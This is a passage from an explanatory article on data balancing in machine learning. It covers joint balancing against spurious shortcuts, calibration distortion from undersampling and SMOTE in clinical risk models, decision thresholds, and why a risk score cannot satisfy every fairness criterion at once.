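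With equal cells, half the people would instead be blond. Equalising the cells by undersampling would leave 1,387 photographs in each and discard 97% of the data.

An early experiment shows how much the choice of balancing scheme matters. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained models to classify short biographies into 28 professions. They measured the typical gap between women's and men's true positive rates across professions.

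| Training data | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3% | 16.0 points |
| Equal numbers of women and men overall | 82.3% | 15.6 points |
| Equal numbers within each profession | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| Equal numbers in every combination of gender and profession | 74.7% | 7.4 points |

Equalising the overall numbers of men and women barely changed the gap. Gender is independent of profession in both of the last two rows, but only in the last row are rare professions also as frequent as common ones. This probably explains much of that row's extra loss of accuracy.

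### When joint balancing is enough

Schrouff and colleagues asked when a model trained on jointly balanced data would be both robust and optimal. A model is robust if its average error stays the same however strongly the outcome and background are linked, and optimal if no model of its type can achieve a lower error.

They imagine splitting each input into three parts. In an animal photograph, one part depends only on the animal, such as its body shape. Another depends only on the background, such as snow. The third, which they call entangled, depends on both, such as fur whose colour varies with the animal's environment.

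Joint balancing gives a robust and optimal model if two conditions hold. First, among animals of the same kind, the animal part must not vary with the background. For example, bears on snow must have the same range of shapes as bears on grass. Second, once the data are balanced, the animal part must contain all the information in the photograph about the kind of animal. If fur colour or another detail still gives extra information, the best model for the balanced data will use it and may make mistakes when the background changes.

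These conditions are sufficient for balancing to work, but not necessary. They also apply to the best possible model, whereas a real network may fail to separate the animal from the background, and balancing cannot ensure that it does.

### Four cases

Whether the conditions hold depends partly on what causes what. In object recognition, the label causes the features, since being a bear determines how the animal looks. In predicting whether readers will find a review helpful, the features cause the label, since readers respond to the text. Schrouff and colleagues built four tasks to compare the possibilities. The last three columns of the table come from test data without the artificial association. The equalized odds gap is the difference in average predictions between groups with the same true outcome, so 0 is best.

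| Task | Training data | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy without the association | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a purely spurious link | Original | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Digits with a purely spurious link | Jointly balanced | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Helpful reviews | Class-balanced | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
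| Helpful reviews | Jointly balanced | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Digits with a second hidden factor | Jointly balanced | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Digits with entangled features | Jointly balanced | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

In one experiment, a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and colour was a purely spurious cue. The researchers replaced the top of each image with coloured noise, which was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. Red and blue were about equally common, as were low and high digits, so group or class balancing alone would have changed little. Joint balancing raised test accuracy from 0.72 to 0.88 and worst-group accuracy from 0.38 to 0.84. The researchers could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal representation at better than chance, which suggests that the model had stopped using it.

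**Features that cause the label.** For the review task, the researchers added meaningless suffixes to common words in Amazon reviews, turning "the" into "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". A hidden variable influenced both the suffix and the helpfulness rating. Joint balancing made the model much fairer, but its accuracy was 0.57, compared with 0.66 for the class-balanced model, when each was tested on data like its own training data. Part of that gap arose because joint balancing removed a shortcut that still worked in the class-balanced data. On data without the association, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate (0.58 against 0.56).

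In this experiment, the digit images also contained a second hidden factor, a green cross on the left or right whose position was linked to both the digit and the colour. After digit and colour were balanced, the model could still use the cross as a shortcut. Its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.65 when the cross no longer predicted the digit.

**Entangled features.** In the last task, the noise was blue if the digit was high, if a separate attribute Z equalled 1, or both, and red otherwise. With digit and Z balanced, the four combinations are equally common and three of them are blue. All red cases then have a low digit, and two-thirds of blue cases have a high one. If a model could use only colour, its best predicted probability of a high digit would average 2/3 when Z = 1 and 1/3 when Z = 0, although half the digits in each group are high. So predictions can depend on Z even when the outcome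 does not. In the test data, colour depended on Z alone. A model that had learned that red means low would misclassify every high digit on red, which fits the worst-group accuracy of 0.

### Balanced data do not come from a world without the link

Schrouff and colleagues prove that the weights used to balance data jointly can create new links while removing the misleading one, so the balanced data cannot always be treated as a sample from a world in which that link never existed.

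Imagine 400 reviews, 200 well written and 200 badly written. Half of each group carries a meaningless mark that happens to be associated with higher ratings.

| | Marked, well written | Marked, badly written | Unmarked, well written | Unmarked, badly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rated helpful | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Weighted total after joint balancing | 67 | 133 | 133 | 67 |

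Of the 200 marked reviews, 150 are helpful and 50 are not. Joint balancing evens these numbers out by giving each helpful review a weight of 2/3 and each unhelpful one a weight of 2. It reverses these weights for unmarked reviews. After weighting, the mark no longer predicts helpfulness, but only a third of the marked reviews are well written, compared with two thirds of the unmarked ones. If the mark had never been linked to ratings, half of each group would be well written.

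This can undermine a later attempt to make the model fair. A common method penalises the model during training whenever its predictions differ between groups. In the original 400 reviews, a model could base its predictions on writing quality without being penalised, because good writing was equally common in marked and unmarked reviews. In the balanced data, using quality gives marked reviews lower scores, so the penalty steers the model away from the feature it should use.

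Schrouff and colleagues tested the penalty on the Amazon reviews. With the original data, a medium or strong penalty made accuracy nearly constant however strongly the suffix was linked to the label. With jointly balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was generally lower at similar penalty strengths. They therefore recommend using the penalty without balancing the data first when the features cause the label.

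The digit tasks used a different penalty, which compares groups only among cases with the same outcome. Adding it to joint balancing made little difference when the link was purely spurious, but greatly improved worst-group accuracy when the features were entangled. With a second hidden factor, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the model came to rely entirely on the green cross.

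### Finding out why balancing fell short

Developers rarely know the full causal structure of their data. Schrouff and colleagues used the CelebA hair-colour task to show how developers might narrow down the reasons for a failure. The researchers tested every model on jointly balanced photographs.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
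| Jointly balanced data | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Jointly balanced data, after pre-training on ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Original data with a fairness penalty | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Joint balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy, but it was still 17 points below overall accuracy. The researchers assumed that the label causes the features and considered three explanations for this gap: a poor internal representation, entangled features or a second hidden factor.

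They first pre-trained the network on the much larger ImageNet collection to improve its representation. Accuracy rose, but the equalized odds gap hardly changed, so a poor representation probably wasn't the main problem. Next they trained on the original data with the penalty that compares people with the same hair colour. They expected this to leave the model using only the reliable part of the image if the features were entangled, but to make worst-group accuracy collapse if there was a second hidden factor. Worst-group accuracy fell to 0.15.

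The test therefore points to another factor, but the researchers could not identify it. None of CelebA's other 39 labelled attributes correlated strongly enough to explain the result, so the cause may be several weak correlations or something unlabelled. The diagnosis is also tentative because the balanced training set had only 4,096 photographs and the test set 400. The model in the last row had the smallest equalized odds gap, 0.00, but also the lowest worst-group accuracy, so a small gap alone does not show that a model works well for every group.

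### Simple balancing against more elaborate methods

Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing with more complicated methods in 2021, on four standard benchmarks:

- In CelebA, gender is a shortcut to hair colour.
- In Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, water or land is a shortcut to the type of bird.
- In CivilComments, mentions of a group such as women or Muslims are a shortcut to whether an online comment is toxic.
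- In MultiNLI, words such as "no" and "never" are a shortcut to whether one sentence contradicts another.

In this research, a "group" usually means a combination of outcome and attribute, such as blond men, so the papers' "group balancing" is joint balancing with equal-sized cells.

| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% |
| Class balancing by undersampling | 69.6% |
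| Class balancing by reweighted sampling | 76.2% |
| Joint balancing by reweighted sampling | 78.4% |
| Joint balancing by undersampling | 78.8% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 80.5% |

The last method, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest error, led overall only because of MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and undersampling scored 68.9%. On the other three benchmarks, undersampling averaged 82.2% and this more complex method averaged 81.3%. Undersampling also trained about seven times faster. Reweighted sampling, which keeps all the examples, scored only 69.6% on MultiNLI, so the loss of data does not explain undersampling's weak result there. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI matters in too few cases for balancing to help much.

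Knowing the shortcut mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Every method needed a validation set with labels for the shortcut attribute, and worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points when the researchers chose models by average accuracy instead.

A later method, last-layer retraining, reduces the amount of data that needs joint balancing. Developers train a network normally, then replace its final layer with one fitted to a small held-out dataset, and only that dataset needs to be balanced. The method sometimes seemed to help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

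One study varied the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the larger ones, keeping the total amount of data fixed. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. The apparent gains from methods that didn't use group labels came from balancing the groups indirectly. For example, balancing the classes or giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong can make the groups somewhat more equal.

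Hill and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, so exactly equal groups are not always best. On most benchmarks, though, equal groups are at least close to the best mix, and further refinement brings little improvement. The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a separate weight for each example, but its average worst-group accuracy was only 1.0 percentage point higher than that of last-layer retraining with equal groups.

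The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of method. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), resampling by some groupings made models fairer, while resampling by others reduced worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups.

### Models that learn from images and captions

The benchmarks above have one outcome and one known shortcut. Models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with web captions, can apply any label to any picture, so they have far more associations to balance. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 such models to see how much balancing helps.

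They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one group, such as rating "man" as more likely than "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of either. Association bias is a link between a group and something else, such as an occupation. Their algorithm gives every image–caption pair a probability of being kept, chosen so that the genders reach their target shares and gender has almost no correlation with any listed occupation. It removed about 10% of the pairs.

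Balancing reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used at the end of training, so balancing the data for only the final 10% of training had a large effect. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that came early or late. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing from the start.

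They also tried removing the link between gender and proxies such as computers and briefcases. A model might otherwise connect pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines and other pictures link machines with men. Adding constraints for the proxies reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once. This complicates Schrouff and colleagues' suggestion to control for all observed factors when there may be a second shortcut.

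Balancing improved image classification on average but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions, because it also left fewer pictures of people in the data. Most classification benchmarks contain few people, but more than 40% of the pictures in COCO, a common test of caption matching, show them.

The trade-off disappeared with a newer type of model, SigLIP, trained on 10 billion examples after poorly matched captions were removed. Balancing raised how often it found the right caption on COCO from 86.0% to 87.1%. The largest gender gap for any occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on a set of faces and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday scenes. Most of the gap remained in both sets, and the researchers conclude that balancing is useful but insufficient on its own.

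### Shortcuts without labels

Joint balancing requires developers to know the shortcut and label it. General-purpose models may use thousands of shortcuts that nobody has listed, and larger models do not reliably avoid them. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 image–text models without further training. Model size correlated with ordinary accuracy on ImageNet (0.68) and worst-group accuracy on CelebA (0.48), but barely with performance on UrbanCars (0.05), where both the background and a nearby object are misleading clues to the type of car.

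The training data mattered more. Models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The filter selected images that matched their captions well and did not equalise frequencies, so the result is evidence for data quality more than for balancing. The averages also cover models of different designs.

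Further training on ordinary data may not help either. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a component of an image model that responded to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. The component did so in 61.5% of the images before the model was fine-tuned for the task and 62.5% afterwards. This is probably because the annotations followed consistent conventions in the fine-tuning data too, so using them still helped.

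Adding examples in which a shortcut fails is more promising, even when the aim is not exact balance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 types of misleading clue from questions about pictures, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. None scored above 37.9%, while random guessing would give 40.7%. The scores are lower than they would be on a random selection of questions, because GPT-4o had answered all the original questions wrongly. But on artificial pictures containing the same clues, every model scored at least 30 points lower than on ordinary questions.

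Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on artificial pictures in which the obvious clue was wrong. Its accuracy on types of clue absent from the fine-tuning data rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. That test covered only about 25 types, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the result suggests that a model can learn to rely less on shortcuts in general. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points, because many clues that mislead a model in unusual pictures are useful in typical ones.

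A similar method works on the reward models that score chatbot answers during training. These can learn to prefer long, vague or jargon-filled answers because the answers people chose often have those features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes fine-tuning on added pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is labelled as the worse one. This reduced miscalibration against human judgements by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, but only 3.4% for length. The fine-tuning data also included ordinary examples sampled proportionally from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' comparisons, to keep the added pairs from distorting the models' other preferences.

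## What does balancing a rare outcome do to predicted probabilities?

To decide whether to treat a patient, doctors often need to weigh the probability of illness against the harm of treatment. Class balancing distorts that probability. A model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people fits its predictions to a 50% rate of illness, so it overstates the risk in a population where illness is rare.

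### How a 7.5% risk becomes a score of 0.80

Suppose 2% of the patients in a dataset of 10,000 have a disease, so 200 are ill and 9,800 are healthy. To balance the classes by undersampling, a developer keeps all 200 ill patients and a random 200 of the healthy ones, which is 1 in 49.

Suppose the full dataset has 40 ill and 490 healthy people with a certain set of symptoms, so their risk is 40/530, or about 7.5%. The balanced sample keeps all 40 ill people but on average only 10 of the healthy ones, so the risk appears to be 40/50. A model that learns the balanced data perfectly will give these patients a score of 0.80, more than ten times their true risk.

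Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting patients. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds of illness given the symptoms = odds of illness beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the symptoms are among ill people than among healthy people. Here 20% of ill people have them (40 of 200) and 5% of healthy people do (490 of 9,800), so the ratio is 4. Multiplying the initial odds of illness by this ratio gives the odds for someone with symptoms. In the balanced data the initial odds are 1 to 1, so the odds with symptoms are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. In the population the initial odds are 1 to 49, so the odds with symptoms are 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%.

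To correct a score *s* from a model trained on 50/50 data, the developer puts the true base rate π back in:

true risk = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

| Score after 50/50 training | True risk if the base rate is 2% | True risk if the base rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.80 | 7.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.98 | 50.0% | 92.5% |

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, write the correction in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Undersampling adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, and the correction subtracts it. When 1 in 49 healthy patients is kept, that amount is log 49, or about 3.9. A constant shift leaves the patients in the same order, so neither the inflation nor the correction changes the AUC.

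The formula assumes that only the outcome's frequency changed. Ill people in the training data must have the same mix of symptoms as ill people in the population, and the same must hold for healthy people. Random undersampling meets this condition. The developer also needs to know the base rate, and the model must have learned the balanced data well, because the formula does nothing about its other errors. (A developer who balanced ill and healthy people separately within each group would need a separate correction for each, because base rates can differ between groups.)

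### The shift in clinical models

Real models closely match the arithmetic. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated 24 situations with logistic regression, a simple, common risk model. They measured the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. It is 0 for a well-calibrated model and negative for one that overstates risk.

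Bayes' rule predicts a calibration intercept of about −4.6 after balancing an outcome with a 1% base rate, −2.2 for a 10% base rate and −0.8 for 30%. In the simulations, the median intercepts after balancing were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7 respectively. Without balancing, the medians were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the median AUC.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 real patients. The rarer outcome made up between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. The tasks included predicting undiagnosed diabetes, sepsis survival and death in intensive care, and the models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. The researchers invited the developers of several published models to retrain them on the original data and on data balanced 1:1 in three ways, changing nothing else.

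The three methods were random undersampling, random oversampling, and the synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE). SMOTE creates artificial cases of the rarer outcome. It takes a real case, picks one of the most similar cases with the same outcome, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them. If the two cases are patients aged 50 and 60, the new patient's age might be 53.

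Andersen and colleagues kept the outcome at its natural frequency in the test data. On a balanced test set, the inflated scores would have looked correct. The table compares the calibration intercepts of four of their models with the intercept that Bayes' rule predicts from the base rate.

| Predicted outcome and base rate | Model | Prediction from Bayes' rule | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
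|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, 11.1% | Logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Surviving sepsis, 92.6% | Boosted trees | 2.53 | −0.46 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0% | Boosted trees | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, 4.6% | Boosted trees | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling produced roughly the predicted shift every time. The sepsis model predicts survival, the more common outcome, so balancing made its predicted probabilities too low and its intercept positive. SMOTE produced only part of the shift in the last two rows, as did oversampling in the last row. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees and can fit data very closely, so they can probably confine the effect of the added cases to small regions around the real ones. The sepsis model had only three inputs,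 so it was less able to do this.

Across all the datasets, AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, while Brier scores worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Lower scores are better, and the score reflects both calibration and ranking ability. For a healthy patient, the squared difference is 0.64 if the predicted risk is 80% and about 0.006 if it is 7.5%.

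These increases are large for rare outcomes, where even an uninformative model can have a low Brier score. For undiagnosed diabetes, predicting the 4% base rate for everyone would give a score of 0.038. The boosted trees scored 0.027 when trained on the original data and 0.184 after undersampling. They ranked people equally well in both cases, with an AUC of 0.83, but after undersampling their probabilities were far less accurate than the base rate alone.

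There were exceptions in which balancing improved a score. For low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. For cardiovascular death, SMOTE improved the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.176, but the model trained on the original data was already badly calibrated.

Andersen and colleagues tested only 1:1 ratios, and a ratio closer to the real one would distort predicted probabilities less. In the 2% example, training data with 20% ill patients would multiply the odds by about 12 instead of 49.

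### Smaller damage in tree models

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that SMOTE harmed calibration much less than undersampling did. The study used two tree-based models, random forests and gradient boosting, on five public datasets with 768 to 8,000 records. To measure expected calibration error, Liu sorted the predictions into ten ranges, compared the average prediction in each range with the observed frequency, and averaged the gaps.

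| Training | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weighting | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

(The last two rows add a repair step, described below.)

Liu concludes that SMOTE usually improves ranking enough to justify a small loss of calibration. This may not hold for simpler models, since logistic regression's predicted probabilities showed the full shift from SMOTE in the study by Andersen and colleagues. Class weighting, which counts cases of the rarer outcome more heavily, also shifts the probabilities. In logistic regression, counting each ill patient 49 times has the same effect as adding 48 copies.

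The worst result came from a dataset with 34 positive cases among 2,417. Undersampling left about 50 training examples, and calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. To test whether the small sample caused this, Liu trained a random forest on another random sample of the same size and got almost the same error, 0.397. Liu therefore attributes the increase in this dataset mainly to the loss of data.

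But the comparison sample was also balanced, so the test cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balance. Separating them would require a small sample at the natural proportions, which in this dataset would contain on average less than one positive case. Undersampling also did harm where data were less scarce, raising calibration error from 0.022 to 0.123 in a dataset with 1,915 positive cases among 8,000.

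### Why the formula fails for synthetic cases

If balancing only shifts the base rate, the formula should correct the predicted probabilities. Liu applied it to gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE, and the average calibration error did not change significantly (0.090 before, 0.096 after).

The likely reason is that SMOTE changes the characteristics of the ill people in the data as well as their number. New cases always fall between existing ones, so they concentrate in the middle of the ill group and are scarce at its edges. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), describes mathematical work showing that the distribution of SMOTE's artificial cases generally differs from that of the real ones, and that its density falls to zero near the boundary of the real distribution.

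For the disease with a 2% base rate, SMOTE has to multiply the number of ill patients by 49 overall, but it might multiply them by only 10 in some region at the edge of the group. If that region has 10 ill and 90 healthy people, their true risk is 10%. SMOTE raises the number of ill people to 100, so the model learns a risk of 53%. The correction formula divides the odds by 49, which turns this overestimate into an underestimate of 2.2%.

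A similar problem arises when a model confines the added cases to small regions. In the last row of the intercept table, the formula would subtract about 3 from every log-odds value, although the SMOTE model was off by only 0.36.

### Can recalibration undo the damage?

Recalibration estimates the correction from data instead. The developer takes a labelled sample in which the outcome has its natural frequency, compares the model's scores with the actual outcomes, and fits a rule that converts scores into probabilities.

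Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, found that recalibration often failed to correct the miscalibration caused by balancing, and that recalibrated models were rarely better calibrated than models trained on the original data. They simulated 18 situations with different base rates, sample sizes and numbers of predictors, generated 2,000 datasets for each, and tested six algorithms with and without four balancing methods. Liu, by contrast, used recalibration to reduce the SMOTE models' calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, below the 0.052 of models trained on the original data.

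Much of this disagreement comes from what each study means by recalibration.

| Repair | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Shifts every log-odds by an amount calculated from the base rates |
| Intercept only (Carriero and colleagues) | Shifts every log-odds by an amount estimated from data |
| Platt scaling (Liu) | Fits an S-shaped curve to the scores |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | Shifts the log-odds and also stretches or shrinks them |
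| Isotonic regression (Liu) | Fits any series of steps that never goes down |

Adjusting a model's intercept can correct predictions that are too high on average, but not predictions that are too extreme, where the high ones are too high and the low ones too low. The calibration slope measures this second problem. Its ideal value is 1, and lower values mean that the predictions are too extreme. In one of Carriero and colleagues' scenarios with a 2% base rate, SMOTE reduced the slope of a boosted tree model from 0.84 to 0.22, and their intercept adjustment could not change it. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the same kind of adjustment for logistic regression. It corrected the average risk in nearly every scenario, but balancing had also made many slopes worse.

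Liu's methods can also correct overly extreme predictions, so the two findings are compatible. But Liu's result is weaker evidence for SMOTE than it seems, because Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models. The study therefore does not show whether they would beat recalibrated models trained on the original data. Recalibration also used up 30% of the training data. The recalibrated SMOTE models had an AUC of 0.848, slightly below the 0.850 of ordinarily trained models, so they had lost the gain in ranking that was meant to justify SMOTE.

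Phelps and colleagues prove that the usual form of Platt scaling cannot fully correct a model that has learned undersampled data perfectly. It fits the log-odds of the true risk as a straight-line function of the score, but under Bayes' rule they are a straight-line function of the score's log-odds. Using the score's log-odds as the input solves the problem. The usual form does suit models whose scores are pushed towards 0.5 in a particular way. For other models, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a more flexible curve to the log-odds.

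None of these repairs can restore ranking ability that a model lost because undersampling discarded data. Balancing followed by recalibration is therefore worthwhile only if balancing improves the ranking. Carriero and colleagues found some cases where it did. With a 2% base rate, undersampling raised the AUC of a support vector machine from 0.71 to 0.84 and that of a random forest from 0.78 to 0.82, but logistic regression on the original data also reached 0.84.

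### When only a yes or no is needed

The case for balancing is stronger when the user needs a label rather than a probability. Most software flags a case as positive when its predicted probability exceeds 0.5. If a disease affects 2% of patients, few will have a risk above 50%, and even a good model may flag nobody. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with a 1% base rate, ordinary models typically found none of the positive cases at this threshold. Balancing the training data made them flag more cases.

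Lowering the threshold has much the same effect on classification as balancing the data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues illustrate this with 3,369 women who had surgery for a tumour near the ovaries. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. At a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression trained on the original data detected only 31% of the malignant tumours and classified 96% of the benign ones as benign. The researchers then either balanced the training data or lowered the threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. Both approaches detected between 69% and 75% of the malignant tumours and classified between 74% and 78% of the benign ones as benign.

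The similarity follows from Bayes' rule. A score of 0.5 after balanced training corresponds to a true risk equal to the base rate, as the second row of the conversion table shows. Balancing the data and keeping the 0.5 threshold is therefore an indirect way of setting the threshold at the base rate.

The base rate is seldom the right threshold, because the best one depends on the costs of errors. Suppose a false alarm costs *F*, a missed case costs *M*, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient with risk *p*, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and not flagging has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when

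p > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is a 10% risk. Doctors who treat everyone above that threshold accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

For the disease with a 2% base rate, balanced training with a threshold of 0.5 is right only if a missed case is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio comes from the rarity of the disease rather than a judgement about harm, so it would change if the disease became more common, even if the harm of missing a case stayed the same.

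Doctors who apply their own threshold to uncorrected scores can make worse mistakes. With a threshold of 10%, the patient with a true risk of 7.5% should go untreated, but their score of 0.80 is well above the threshold. Even a patient with a true risk of 0.23% would reach it with a score of 0.10, and treating people at that risk means about 441 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. A doctor who knew about the balancing could apply the same 10% rule by raising the threshold on the scores to 0.84.

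In the tumour study, van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured these consequences with net benefit, which counts correct treatments and subtracts unnecessary ones, weighted by the harm the threshold implies. Models trained on balanced data had negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% or more, so treating nobody would have been better than following the model.

### The evidence on SMOTE after 25 years

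SMOTE dates from 2002, and more than 34,000 works had cited it by November 2026, when Intharah and colleagues published their review. They compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six learning algorithms on each. SMOTE had the higher G-mean, which combines the shares of positive and negative cases classified correctly, in 83.5% of the 636 comparisons. It had the higher AUC in only 49.7% and a worse Brier score in 74%.

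G-mean, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold, so this pattern suggests that SMOTE mostly moves the threshold. A direct comparison using random forests and gradient boosting supports this, as tuning the threshold on the original data gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE, by a median of about 0.04.

Independent studies have also mostly found that oversampling worsens calibration. Intharah and colleagues searched a medical database and found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine found that oversampling made it worse, four found no harm and one had mixed results. Researchers who develop or use these methods rarely check calibration. None of the 71 experimental studies in the review's main collection measured it, and only 2 of the 110 applications that the reviewers examined in full did so.

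Another common mistake is resampling the whole dataset before setting aside test cases, which the developers did in 46 of those 110 applications. Some artificial training cases were then partly copies of test cases, which inflates SMOTE's measured performance.

Balancing seems to help weaker algorithms. The review describes a 2019 benchmark of 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881, but that benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles or tuned thresholds. Intharah and colleagues tested SMOTE on TabPFN-3.5, a much stronger model pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data, and found that it lowered the model's AUC by a median of 0.017 and raised its Brier score by 0.012.

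Undersampling can also shorten training, which is useful even if predictions don't improve. Records of fraud or wildfires can run to millions of rows, nearly all of them negative, and training a complex model on every row may take too long. A developer who discards negatives at random knows what share remains and can use Bayes' rule to correct the predicted probabilities.

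## Should differences between groups' base rates be kept or evened out?

Breast cancer is roughly a hundred times as common in women as in men. Suppose that 1% of the women and 0.01% of the men at a clinic have it, and that a test result is 20 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, a woman with that result has a 17% risk and a man has a 0.2% risk. If a developer took equal numbers of women and men and balanced the data jointly, so that sex no longer predicted the disease, a model trained on that data would give both patients a risk of 9%, which is little more than half the woman's true risk and 46 times the man's.

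Arrest rates are a less reliable guide to real differences between groups than cancer rates are. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but it can only find out whom the police arrested again. If one group has more rearrests, its members may reoffend more often, or the police may catch them more often. Evening out the arrest rates might therefore remove an error, unlike evening out the cancer rates, which discards useful information.

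### Why a risk score cannot pass every fairness test

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who had no later arrest were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high-risk as white defendants who had no later arrest. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

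Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they are connected:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

where:

- p is the group's base rate
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags

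The formula follows from counting correct and false flags. The model correctly flags a share p × TPR of the group, and for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the share falsely flagged by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate.

If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ (unless the model makes no false flags or no correct ones). Here is the result for 1,000 people from each group in the town when PPV and TPR are both 0.6.

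| | Group A (base rate 10%) | Group B (base rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 300 |
| Ill people flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Healthy people | 900 | 700 |
| Healthy people flagged | 40 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 17.1% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and ill people are equally likely to be flagged in either. But a healthy person from B is almost four times as likely to be flagged as a healthy person from A.

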